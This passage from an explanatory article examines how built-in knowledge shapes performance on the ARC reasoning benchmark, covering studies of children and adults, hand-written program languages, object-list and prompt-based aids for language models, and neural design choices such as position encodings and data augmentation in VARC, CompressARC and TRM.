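Children could help separate the two, since they have had less time to learn. In *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) considered the original ARC puzzles too hard for children, so they made simpler ones with a single demonstration pair and grids of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 cells. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam solved eight of them on a tablet.

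| Age | Correct on the 3 by 3 puzzles | Correct on the 5 by 5 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 17.2% | Not tested |
| 6 to 8 | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| 9 to 11 | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| 12 and over | 80.4% | 64.8% |

The youngest children did badly, although at that age they should have the core priors, or be close to having them under ARC Prize's limit of four years. Their poor results don't prove that they lacked the priors. Their most common mistake was to copy one of the grids they had been shown, which earlier research also found young children doing on other visual analogies. They may have seen the objects but not yet been able to apply a relation from one pair to another. The test is supposed to measure that ability, so improvement with age is compatible with Chollet's theory.

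It also fits the view that children gradually learn what they need at school. The results for the oldest group count slightly against that view, since teenagers and adults did little better than nine- to eleven-year-olds on one set and worse on the other. However, the study was small and informal, and parents sometimes helped.

### Does adult experience count as acquired knowledge?

What people learn from years of screens, video games and school geometry clearly counts as acquired knowledge under Chollet's definitions. That knowledge matters to the test only if it helps people solve it. People do try to use it on ARC-AGI-3. Liu and colleagues collected 144 completed plays of the public games by 64 people recruited online, and in 37 of them (25.7%) the player compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One player took an object for a teleporting pipe like those in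 the Mario games, and dropped the idea when it did not behave like one. The true share is probably higher, since people do not say everything they think. But a comparison can waste actions, as this one did, so the figure does not show how much players gained.

Even a small advantage in speed would affect the score. Dubey and colleagues began with an even simpler game, which people finished in about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. ARC-AGI-3's formula would give the second group a score of about 21% relative to the first, although both groups were ordinary people. ARC-AGI-3 has no such pictures, so the remaining advantage should be smaller. But players may still know from other games that trying every button helps. Dubey and colleagues mention priors about games in general, such as that moving up and to the right usually means progress, but did not test them.

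Chollet and colleagues, who designed ARC-AGI-2, asked its human testers about their occupation, industry, technical experience, programming, mathematics and puzzle-solving. None of these had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. The designers conclude that the puzzles measure general problem-solving rather than specialized knowledge or skills.

This is good evidence that programmers and puzzle enthusiasts have no large advantage over other adults. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of schooling and screens, because almost everyone in such a sample has had plenty of both, which leaves no one to compare them with. The other samples have the same limitation. The online group in the study by Ahn and colleagues averaged 15.3 years of education, and nearly all were native English speakers.

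Ahn and colleagues also found support for the designers. As Chollet had expected, practice did not raise people's scores. Over up to 75 puzzles, people began drawing their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate, though tiredness may have hidden some learning.

The foundation also argues that people and AI systems receive the same information about ARC-AGI-3, so neither has an advantage. Both do receive the same instructions, but the objection concerns what test-takers know beforehand. A direct test would compare people with very different amounts of schooling and experience with screens, as Dehaene, Izard and colleagues did for geometry with the Munduruku. None of these studies of ARC made this kind of comparison.

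How much the objection matters depends on the machine. A system with only core knowledge would be compared with people who know more, so its score would understate how well it learns. A language model, however, also has acquired knowledge. Liu and colleagues found comparisons to outside knowledge, such as the board game peg solitaire, in 26 of 119 successful AI runs (21.8%), a rate close to the human one. Acquired knowledge may therefore give people no advantage over the model, but neither relies on core knowledge alone.

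Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests include rules that contradict familiar expectations. Such rules would make acquired knowledge less useful, but they could also favor test-takers who lack it. Dubey's players took longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, so a learner that had never seen a ladder or an ice cream would have had an advantage over them.

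## How are priors written into a system by hand?

People bring core knowledge to an ARC puzzle without effort, but a computer starts with only lists of numbers. Neural networks can get priors from their design and their training data. In the older method, programmers write the priors by hand. They can put them into the operations of a programming language, a description that replaces the grid, or the instructions given to a language model.

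All three methods raise scores but make them harder to interpret. Solving an ARC puzzle is largely a matter of abstraction: deciding which cells form an object, which features matter and which kinds of change are worth considering. If a programmer has already made some of these decisions, the score partly measures the programmer's ability to abstract rather than the system's.

### Searching for a program

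The first method uses a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem. As ARC Prize describes it, the designer writes concepts common in the puzzles, such as rotation and mirroring, as basic operations. A search then combines these operations until it finds a program that turns every demonstration input into the correct output. That program produces the answer to the test.

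One of the puzzles that Favole and colleagues solved this way has a grey bar with coloured dots on either side. The dots move to the bar until they touch it, and then turn grey. In this smaller version, 5 is grey and 2 is red:

```
input           output
0 2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0       0 5 0 0 0
5 5 5 5 5       5 5 5 5 5
0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 5 0
0 0 0 2 0       0 0 0 0 0
```

A program that solves it could look like this:

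```
objects = find_connected_objects(grid)
bar     = largest(objects)
for each object except bar: slide it towards bar until blocked
for each object: recolour it grey
```

A search that starts with the shortest programs tries single operations first. Recolouring alone leaves the dots in the wrong places, so four cells are wrong, as many as if the program had done nothing. Sliding alone leaves two cells wrong, because the dots are still red. The search then tries pairs of operations and finds that sliding and then recolouring fits. The reverse order fits too. So does a program that gives the dots the colour of the bar instead of a fixed grey, although its answer would be different if the bar in the test input were blue.

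The search only selected and ordered the operations. The language's designer supplied the ideas that touching cells form an object and that an object can slide until something blocks it.

### How quickly the number of programs grows

Choosing from *b* operations at each of *n* steps gives *b*<sup>*n*</sup> possible programs. In *Solving ARC with non-procedural program induction*, Neumann and Pintér identify this exponential growth as the main drawback of the method.

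| Operations in the language | Two steps | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 55 | 3,025 | 166,375 | 503 million |
| 160 | 25,600 | 4.1 million | 105 billion |

The real numbers are larger, because most operations also have settings, such as which colour to use or which objects to move. If each of the 160 operations had ten possible settings, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> five-step programs.

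Designers can shrink the search by giving every value a type, which rules out operations such as rotating a number or adding a colour to a shape. They can also discard operations that have recently done badly, and they can try short programs first, which builds in a preference for simplicity.

Designers can also add operations. If a language has 55 operations, its designer might add one that slides every other object to the largest and recolours it to match. The solution to the grey bar puzzle, previously one of 3,025 two-step programs, would then be one of 56 single operations. The addition would barely lengthen the search on other puzzles, since the number of five-step programs would rise by only about 9%. *The ARC Benchmark*, which reviews early solvers, calls it "tempting to define more and more primitives", meaning basic operations, but points out that this makes a system less intelligent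 by Chollet's measure.

### The 2020 winner and Hodel's language

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won the first ARC contest in 2020 with about 20% of the hidden puzzles. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* describes the winning program. Wind wrote 142 functions that each transform a grid. The program applies them to the input, then applies them again to the results, and stores all the resulting pieces in a network that records how it made each one. Finally it combines pieces to get as close as possible to the demonstration outputs. It involved no machine learning. (Other researchers put the number of functions at 42, probably because they count variants of the same function once.)

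Other contestants tried decision trees, vision models and cellular automata. According to Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, none of these worked without hand-coded priors, and many contestants wrote their own languages. The article concludes that the contest produced a lot of engineering but no major new solution, which "defeats the purpose of generalization".

Michael Hodel, a later contestant, wrote the best-known DSL for ARC. It has 160 operations, and CodeWords, a software company that built on them, says they took several months to write. According to *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)*, which describes a later version, Hodel wanted the language to be able to express a solution to any ARC puzzle with only a few general operations, each useful for many puzzles. Hodel then wrote a solution in this language for each of the 400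 training puzzles. This shows that the language can express the solutions, but not that a machine can find them, because Hodel solved the puzzles. With 160 operations, there are about 2.7 quadrillion possible seven-line programs, even without counting settings.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used Hodel's solutions to study people's mistakes. The researchers gave a language model a correct program and a person's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program produced that answer. This worked for 49% of the mistakes, with fewer than three changed lines on average. The new programs were usually simpler than the correct ones, as though people had settled for a simpler rule. Hodel's operations therefore seem fairly close to the units in which people think about these puzzles, although several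 different programs often reproduced the same mistake.

The study also shows that unguided search quickly becomes impractical as the number of changed lines grows. LeGris and colleagues tried every possible single-line change to each of the 400 programs, more than 16 million changes in total, or about 40,000 per program. These reproduced only about a quarter of the mistakes on those puzzles. Trying every two-line change would take several hundred million attempts per program. The language model found most of the same matches with 15 suggestions per mistake, because it had learned what plausible code looks like.

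### Letting the system extend its language

DreamCoder, a general program-writing system that several teams have adapted to ARC, creates some of its own operations, so the author doesn't have to write them all by hand. It alternates between two phases, which its developers call waking and sleeping. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve the puzzles. It then looks for useful combinations in those programs during the sleeping phase and adds them to its language as new operations. It also trains a neural network to predict which operations a puzzle will need.

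In 2021 Simon Alford and colleagues gave DreamCoder only five operations and 36 of the easier puzzles, all about symmetry and simple changes such as rotating and cropping. DreamCoder solved some of them and created new operations along the way, so it did that part of the abstraction itself. But the researchers had chosen puzzles that suited the five starting operations, and DreamCoder can only build on what is already in its language. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* reports that a version with a richer starting language solved three times as many puzzles as earlier work, so the hand-written part still mattered a great deal.

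### Solvers without neural networks in 2026

ARC-AGI-2 was meant to make simple program search ineffective. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), its designers removed or redesigned puzzles that were vulnerable to brute force. Two systems from 2026 show how much hand-written priors can still achieve.

Case and Danger present AlexNot, a system with no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the demonstration pairs, weighing the program's errors against its complexity. It improves its programs by evolutionary search, changing candidates at random and keeping the better ones. A set of pattern-matchers based on core knowledge keeps the search manageable by pointing it towards promising programs.

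AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call the score on par with the top three of the 2025 contest. ARC Prize lists those three at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot's score is closest to third place. The contestants also earned their scores on a different, private set of puzzles. The cost comparison is more impressive, since the contest entries cost about $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

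Favole and colleagues published the other system, FairlySymbolic, in November 2026. Most DSL solvers have a fixed way of dividing a grid into objects. FairlySymbolic evolves this choice together with the program. Each candidate solution has three parts:

- a parser, with 44 settings that determine, for example, whether corners connect cells and whether the system looks for holes or dividing lines
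- a program of up to five rules, built from 55 types of action
- a projector, which draws the result as a grid and decides, for example, which object is on top where two overlap

For the grey bar puzzle, the search found a parser that treats the bar as one object and each dot as a separate object, and two rules were then enough. The system therefore chooses an abstraction, which authors usually do for it, but it chooses from options that Favole and colleagues wrote.

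The search also needs to know which of two wrong answers is closer to being right. Counting wrong cells is a poor guide, as the grey bar puzzle showed, where recolouring the dots brought no improvement although it is half of the solution. Favole and colleagues therefore compare objects as well:

distance = object distance + 0.3 × cell distance

The object distance combines errors in the number of objects, their overlap with the correct ones, their colours, their shapes and their positions. This puts objectness into the system a second time, in the feedback that guides the search. With two minutes per puzzle, the full system solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, compared with 153 for a version whose feedback counted only perfectly reproduced demonstration pairs and 107 for random search.

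With about an hour per puzzle, FairlySymbolic solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only three of the 120 in ARC-AGI-2. Among programs that fitted all the demonstration pairs, those with one rule gave the right test answer 95% of the time, compared with 47% for those with four or more. A rich language contains many long programs that fit three examples by accident. Favole and colleagues try to filter these out with another hand-written assumption, which penalizes programs that depend on a rule tied to a colour found in only one demonstration input.

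The system failed on a puzzle with a colour key because it found a program that fitted both demonstration pairs without using the key. The language has no direct way to express that one part of the grid is a key to another, so the search was very unlikely to find the intended rule.

### Object lists in place of grids

The second method codes the perception by hand and leaves the reasoning to a language model. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 50 easy ARC puzzles as text, row by row. It solved at most 13, and its explanation was correct for only three of those.

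"LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus" tests the hypothesis that writing a grid as text breaks up its objects. In a grid ten cells wide, the cells of a horizontal bar are next to each other in the text, while neighboring cells of a vertical bar are ten places apart. The paper compares horizontal and vertical versions of three kinds of puzzle. It also introduces 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles whose grids have a single row, so the text never splits up an object.

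Then they replaced the grids with lists of objects. For the input of the sliding-shape puzzle, such a list would read roughly as follows:

```
object 1: colour red,  size 3, cells (0,0) (1,0) (1,1)
object 2: colour blue, size 4, cells (0,5) (0,6) (1,5) (1,6)
```

The model no longer has to work out which numbers are neighbours or which cells belong together. It still has to find the rule.

| Puzzles (50 of each kind) | Solved from the grid | Solved from the object list |
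|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 13 | 23 |
| 1D-ARC: move by one cell | 33 | 50 |
| 1D-ARC: move by three cells | 12 | 49 |
| 1D-ARC: move until touching | 11 | 37 |
| 1D-ARC: recolour by size | 14 | 40 |
| Fill, horizontal | 46 | 48 |
| Fill, vertical | 1 | 49 |
| Pile, horizontal | 32 | 42 |
| Pile, vertical | 0 | 37 |

The vertical puzzles are the best evidence that splitting up objects hurt GPT-4's performance. It could fill a horizontal shape in 46 cases out of 50 but a vertical one in only one case, although the rule is the same. The difference vanished when GPT-4 was given lists of objects. Its explanations also improved, and were correct for 20 of the 23 ARC puzzles it solved. But it still failed more than half of the easy ARC puzzles, and it often could not move an object by three cells on the 1D-ARC grids, where no objects were split up.

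The object lists came from ARGA, an earlier solver by some of the same researchers. ARGA searches a DSL of only 15 functions and has several hand-designed ways of dividing a grid into objects. Xu and colleagues used the one ARGA selected as best for each puzzle, and they had chosen the 50 puzzles because ARGA had solved them. GPT-4 therefore received a grouping that was known to lead to a solution, which is more help than a general prior about objects.

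The results on a wider range of puzzles suggest that this mattered. A good description of the objects helps a lot when a person or program has already found the right one. On all 400 training puzzles, the object lists raised GPT-4's total from 81 to 97. If the 50 easy puzzles are among those 400, they account for ten of the 16 additional solutions, and the other 350 for only six.

Later work repeated the approach with stronger models and harder puzzles. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* describes a system that extracts objects by fixed rules and records their size, position, shape and holes. A language model then checks the demonstration pairs for 22 hand-chosen patterns of change. The system puts the patterns that recur across pairs into a hint for Grok-4, a model by xAI, which then tries to solve the puzzle. This raised Grok-4's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 16.0% to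 24.4%.

Part of the gain came from letting the model answer several times and taking a vote. In the researchers' own runs, Grok-4 scored 15.0% with neither aid, 17.5% with voting, 20.5% with hints and 24.4% with both. Hints thus raised the score by 5.5 percentage points without voting and 6.9 with it. They also required extra computation, so the comparison does not exactly isolate the effect of the priors.

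The system did best on puzzles about holes, filling and symmetry, which are on its list of patterns. A rival solver without object lists or a DSL solved other puzzles, often ones that require regrouping the objects in a new way. Fixed priors help with puzzles their authors foresaw but can hinder a solver when the right grouping is unusual.

Object-based priors also work well without a language model on simple puzzles, but they are far from enough for ARC. The solver described in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* scored 83.1% on 1D-ARC, where each puzzle is a single row with one simple rule. This was higher than GPT-4's score from raw grids. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, the solver scored 3.0%, and an improved version by Joffe and Eliasmith (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, scored 3.5%.

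### Priors in the prompt

The third method is to describe the priors to a language model in words. KAAR (Knowledge Augmentation for Abstract Reasoning), a system from 2025, does this in stages, ordered by which core knowledge priors depend on which. Objectness comes first, because a system has to find objects before it can count them or compare their shapes. Geometry, topology and number come second, and goal-directedness comes last.

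After each stage, the language model tries to solve the puzzle by planning a solution and turning the plan into a program. The baseline is the same procedure without the added priors. This procedure had done best among nine ways of using language models that the developers compared. They tested reasoning models of the time, including OpenAI's o3-mini, and the priors raised each model's score by about five percentage points. The largest relative improvement was about 65%, which implies that model's score started at roughly 8%.

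The developers argue that the stages reduce interference from irrelevant priors. A puzzle about moving one object does not need a list of symmetries, and the list may mislead the model. Xu and colleagues had seen a similar effect with GPT-4, which solved 23 puzzles when given lists of objects but only 16 when the lists also included the relations between objects, although every added fact was true. A prior is useful partly because it lets a model ignore irrelevant features, and a model given every prior at once loses that benefit.

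KAAR's developers chose the priors, described them and decided on their order. The language model had to work out which priors applied to the puzzle and write the program. It did more of the abstraction than a search over programs in a DSL does, because it could write code that KAAR's developers had not foreseen. It is unclear how much of that ability came from its training, but a model that had learned the priors thoroughly should not have needed to be reminded of them.

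### Building in core knowledge without buying the score

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a good DSL combined with program search might solve ARC. He also warned that developers can increase a system's skill by building in prior knowledge. Knoop and Chollet recommended program search again in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), and again said that brute-force search demonstrates skill, not intelligence.

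The advice is consistent, since Chollet wants all test-takers to start with the same core knowledge. An operation that finds connected objects gives a machine some of that knowledge. One that slides objects to the largest object and recolours them gives it far more than core knowledge, because the operation contains most of the solution to a particular puzzle.

Chollet's formula measures the difference in bits of information. Picking one program out of 3,025 takes about 11.6 bits, and picking one out of 56 takes about 5.8. Suppose the whole solution would take 200 bits in a language that knows only single cells. The solver then has to find 5.8% of the solution with the general operations and 2.9% with the tailor-made one. It gets the same point on the test in both cases, but the formula gives it about half as much credit in the second. Even the general operations supply more than 94% of the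 solution, which is fair only if people start with a similar share.

One way to test whether hand-written operations are general is to see whether those written for one set of puzzles help with another. Favole and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 160 puzzles sorted by concept, to find out what their language lacked, and added operations until it covered nearly all of them. Their score on ConceptARC rose from 36.9% to 99.4%, but they acknowledge that this is almost no evidence of how good the system is. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which they had not targeted, the number solved rose from 73 to 110, so the new operations were more than answers to particular puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the number solved stayed at three.

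By this standard, hand-written priors count as knowledge, but only in a limited way. They carry over to puzzles that use one or two of the same concepts, but fail on puzzles that combine several or introduce a new one.

The best recent systems have moved away from handwritten priors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a group of language model agents that write and test their own programs, and that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model itself identifies which parts of a game are objects. Nobody gave these models a list of objects or operations for the puzzles, so their priors must come mostly from their architecture and training.

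## How do priors enter through architecture and training data?

A neural network can solve ARC puzzles without containing any rule about objects. Its developers still decide how a grid enters the network, how the network's parts connect and which examples it trains on. These decisions act as priors because they make some rules easier to learn than others. The effect is easiest to see in small networks trained on little or nothing besides ARC puzzles. These networks take little compute to train, so developers can remove one feature at a time and train again, an experiment called an ablation.

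### A grid as a line of text

Most of these networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. For each item in its input, a transformer calculates how much information to take from every other item. This calculation does not depend on the order of the items, so developers add a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each item's place. In text, a single number is enough to specify an item's place, because words come in a line.

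To feed a grid to a model as a sequence, a developer writes out its cells row by row. If rows, columns and positions are numbered from zero, the cell in row *r* and column *c* of a grid *w* cells wide is at position *r* × *w* + *c*. Cells that are side by side in the grid stay together in the sequence, but a cell and the one below it are *w* positions apart.

| Two cells | Places apart, grid 7 wide | Places apart, grid 12 wide | Distance in the grid |
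|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 1 | 1 | 0 rows, 1 column |
| One directly above the other | 7 | 12 | 1 row, 0 columns |
| End of one row and start of the next | 1 | 1 | 1 row, 6 or 11 columns |

When a network reads a grid as a single line of cells, row by row, it has to learn a different distance for "directly below" at every grid width. The line also misleadingly puts the end of one row next to the start of the next, although they are on opposite sides of the grid. GPT-4 had this kind of trouble when it could fill horizontal shapes but not vertical ones. A two-dimensional position encoding gives each cell a row and a column, so "directly below" always means one row down in the same column.

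In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate Vision Transformer, a transformer adapted to images, for each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using a million generated examples per puzzle. The standard version, which used one-dimensional positions, solved only 18% of new examples. Many of its answers were the wrong size, including one with 19 cells instead of 20.

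The researchers then padded every grid to the same size before flattening it, added markers for the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and gave each cell two coordinates. These changes raised the share of solved examples to 66%. The remaining failures often involved holes, concave shapes or grids within grids, where the network confused cells of the same colour inside and outside a region. Three more changes raised the share to 75%. The first let the network learn how much weight to give position relative to colour. The second gave it the number of rows and columns separating any two cells. The third labelled each cell with the object it belongs to, as identified by an ordinary image-processing program. The distances between cells helped most and the object labels least.

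These networks did not have to infer a rule from three examples, so their results can't be compared with ARC scores. But the results show that a million examples can fail to make up for a missing spatial prior.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, tested similar priors under ARC's usual conditions, with a single network that has to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles. Their system, VARC, places each grid on a larger canvas and processes it like a photograph. They added its visual priors one after another:

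| Version of VARC | Score on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional positions | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional positions | 43.0% |
| Also reads the canvas in squares of 2 by 2 cells | 45.4% |
| Also trains with grids placed anywhere on the canvas | 48.3% |
| Also trains with grids enlarged by different amounts | 54.5% |

When Hu and colleagues switched only the finished system's positions from two dimensions back to one, the score fell by 3.5 points, to 51.0%, much less than the 16 points that two-dimensional positions appear to add. The other priors probably supply some of the same information. For example, a square of 2 by 2 cells already puts vertical neighbours together. An ablation therefore measures how much a prior adds to the others in the system, so the measured effect of the same prior can vary widely between networks.

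### Symmetry from altered copies

Developers can also supply a prior through the training data. In data augmentation, they make new examples by altering old ones in ways that should not matter. For ARC puzzles, they usually rotate, mirror and recolour the grids.

A grid has eight orientations, since each of the four quarter turns can come with or without a mirror reflection. If the background keeps its colour, the other nine colours can trade places in 9! = 362,880 ways. One puzzle can therefore have up to

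8 × 362,880 = 2,903,040 versions.

Most puzzles have fewer distinct versions because they do not use all the colours. The sliding-shape puzzle has only red and blue besides the background, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 colourings and 576 versions in all.

A network that trains on these recoloured and reoriented versions learns that colours are only labels and that no direction is special. Keeping black fixed as the background colour also builds in a prior. Swapping it with the other colours could give ten times as many versions, but the network would lose the clue that black cells are usually empty space.

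Turning a puzzle might seem to ruin a rule such as "fall down". It does not, as long as the developer turns every grid in the puzzle the same way. Here 3 is a green cell that falls to the bottom, and the second pair is the same example after a quarter turn clockwise:

```
original                 turned
input     output         input     output
0 3 0     0 0 0          0 0 0     0 0 0
0 0 0     0 0 0          0 0 3     3 0 0
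0 0 0     0 3 0          0 0 0     0 0 0
```

The old bottom row is now the left-hand column, and the green cell "falls" to the left. This holds in all the rotated demonstration pairs, so a solver can infer the new rule, apply it to the rotated test input and rotate the answer back. The method would fail only if someone rotated the test input but not the demonstration pairs.

A rotated puzzle has a different rule, however, and developers have to allow for that. Hu and colleagues give each puzzle a label that the network learns to associate with its rule. They give rotated versions their own labels, and use gravity as an example of why this is needed. They keep the original label for copies that they only move or enlarge, assuming that position and size do not change the rule.

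This kind of training also removes a prior that people have. When the examples don't determine the direction, a person may guess that things fall downwards. Training on all orientations equally often gives a network no basis for favoring that guess.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Augmentation makes test-time training practical. A network with millions of weights could memorize three demonstration pairs, so VARC trains on 50 altered versions of each new puzzle as well as the original. With three pairs per version and 100 passes through the data, it processes 51 × 3 × 100 = 15,300 examples in about 70 seconds. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines priors about the structure of grids with adaptation to each puzzle.

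VARC then answers the test input in 510 altered views and takes a vote. It solves 35.9% of puzzles from a single view, 49.8% with voting, and 54.5% when the permitted second guess is also counted. If the network treated the views as fully equivalent, it would give the same answer for each and voting would add nothing. The 14-point gain from voting shows that it has only partly learned these symmetries.

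An ensemble of several VARC networks scored 60.4%, about the same as the human average of 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues measured with two attempts.

### CompressARC: no training puzzles at all

All the models in this table started with random weights and used no text or photographs. The ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public evaluation puzzles.

| Model | Weights | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Main priors |
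|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20% | About 4% | Built-in symmetry, special background, eight directions, shifts by one cell |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | 7 million, plus puzzle labels | ARC and ConceptARC puzzles with altered copies | 44.6% | 7.8% | Symmetry from augmentation |
| Vakde's transformer | Not stated | ARC puzzles with altered copies | 44% | 7% | Three-dimensional positions, symmetry from augmentation |
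| VARC | 18 million | 400 ARC puzzles with generated examples and altered copies | 54.5% | 8.3% | Two-dimensional positions, symmetry, position and scale |

CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) present in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, is the most extreme case. It looks for the shortest description of a single puzzle, on the theory that this description will also contain the most sensible answer. A network turns a block of random numbers into all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one. The description's length, in bits, is the information the network needs in the random numbers plus the information needed to correct its mistakes in the known grids. CompressARC reduces this total over 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes. Nothing constrains the missing grid directly, so the short description determines it.

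CompressARC comes close to directly testing the suggestion that a learner needs little more than a preference for simplicity. It favours simple descriptions, but measures simplicity in a language that Liao and Gu designed for grids. By default, its network treats a puzzle as equally likely if it is rotated, reflected or recoloured, or if its demonstration pairs are reordered. Describing any departure from these symmetries takes extra bits. Liao and Gu built the symmetries into the calculation instead of teaching them with augmented data.

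The CompressARC network also has built-in tables of different shapes for storing information. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. After training, 14 of the 18 tables were empty. One of the other four matched colours to directions, and two stored the positions of the lines between the boxes. The network learned which colour goes with which direction, but its design already included a table with a place for every combination of colour and direction.

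CompressARC can fill in missing areas, crop, connect dots with lines, recognize adjoining cells and move things a short way. It cannot count, detect whether cells are connected, rotate or enlarge a shape, or simulate an agent. Liao and Gu believe that each ability comes from specific layers they designed for it. Of the priors on Chollet's list, CompressARC has part of geometry and objectness but lacks number and goal-directedness.

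For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on each puzzle's demonstration pairs alone. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. The U-Net also lacked CompressARC's search for short descriptions and could not attempt puzzles where the grid changes size, so the built-in priors do not explain the whole difference. Altered copies lowered its score on the training puzzles from 2.5% to 1%.

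CompressARC never trains on the 400 training puzzles, but Liao and Gu used those puzzles to improve its design. Some knowledge of typical ARC puzzles therefore entered the network through its developers. That knowledge would count among the system's priors under Chollet's formula, even though it did not come from training data.

### The Tiny Recursive Model and its labels

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes TRM, a two-layer network that produces an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that the paper won the 2025 contest's first prize for papers. TRM trains on 1,000 randomly altered copies of each example, and its final answer is the most common one across the altered versions.

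In one ablation, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention, the mechanism that determines which cells a transformer draws on when it updates each cell, with a layer that combines cells according to their fixed places in the input. The ARC-AGI-1 score fell from 44.6% to 29.6%, but the score on very hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 74.7% to 87.4%. Fixed connections between places are a good prior for Sudoku because every grid has nine rows and nine columns with the same constraints. They suit ARC less well because its grids vary in size and an object can be anywhere.

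Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a finished copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to check its results. They made three changes:

- **No voting.** With one unaltered view of each puzzle instead of 1,000 altered ones, the score fell from 40% to 29.25%.
- **Fewer revisions.** The network already scored 38.25% after the first step, compared with 40.5% after the last.
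- **Wrong labels.** TRM learns a separate label for each altered version of a puzzle. When the researchers gave it a blank or random label, it solved nothing.

TRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it will later have to solve, but not on the hidden answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each puzzle's label works as a key to a rule the network stored during this training, though they did not look inside the network to confirm this. If they are right, the network without the label holds general knowledge about carrying out rules, and the label holds the rule for a particular puzzle. In that case, TRM cannot attempt a new puzzle until it has trained a label for it.

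TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), imitates the way the brain works at several speeds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* investigated where its score came from. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary, repeated revision during training raised HRM's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design added only about three points. Liao and Gu note that ARC Prize also found that HRM scored 31% after training only on the test puzzles' demonstration pairs, compared with 40.3% when it had the training puzzles too. About three-quarters of its score therefore did not depend on concepts learned from the training puzzles.

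Developers have since improved the design without adding data. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 using the same training examples as TRM and the same altered copies of them. URM, a larger related model, reached 53.8% and 16.0% with twice as many layers of the same kind and twice as much training.

### Vakde's 67-cent transformer

The developer Vakde reached about the same score as TRM with an ordinary transformer and no repeated revision. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training and answering together took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde argues that the figure of "7 million" weights for TRM is misleading, because its labels contain more than 100 million additional weights.

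| Version | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 44% |
| Positions in one dimension instead of three | 24% |
| No puzzle labels | 24% |
| A separate network for each puzzle | 20% |

Vakde thinks that developers should not design priors into a model and dislikes even the altered copies that this model uses. Yet removing the position encoding lowers the model's score by 20 points, or nearly half. Vakde calls the encoding the most obvious way to represent a grid. It is obvious to a person who can see that a grid has rows and columns, but without the encoding the network would have to learn this from examples.

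The model's recolouring also contains a small piece of knowledge about ARC, because it leaves unchanged any colour that appears only in outputs. In a puzzle where closed holes turn yellow, the input contains no yellow, so if recolouring changed yellow to pink, the network could not tell from the input that the holes should turn pink.

The last row of the table seems to conflict with VARC, which scored about ten points higher when it trained on each test puzzle separately than on all of them together. The difference is probably that VARC had already trained on 400 other puzzles. Hu and colleagues suspect that long joint training on the test puzzles erased some of what it had learned from those earlier puzzles. Vakde's separate networks had no earlier training, so each had to learn how grids work from a single puzzle.

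### Generated puzzles as lessons

VARC's network learns a lot from data during its earlier training. Most of the examples come from RE-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that generate new demonstration pairs for each of the 400 training puzzles.

| Generated pairs per training puzzle | VARC's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5% |
| 10 | 38.6% |
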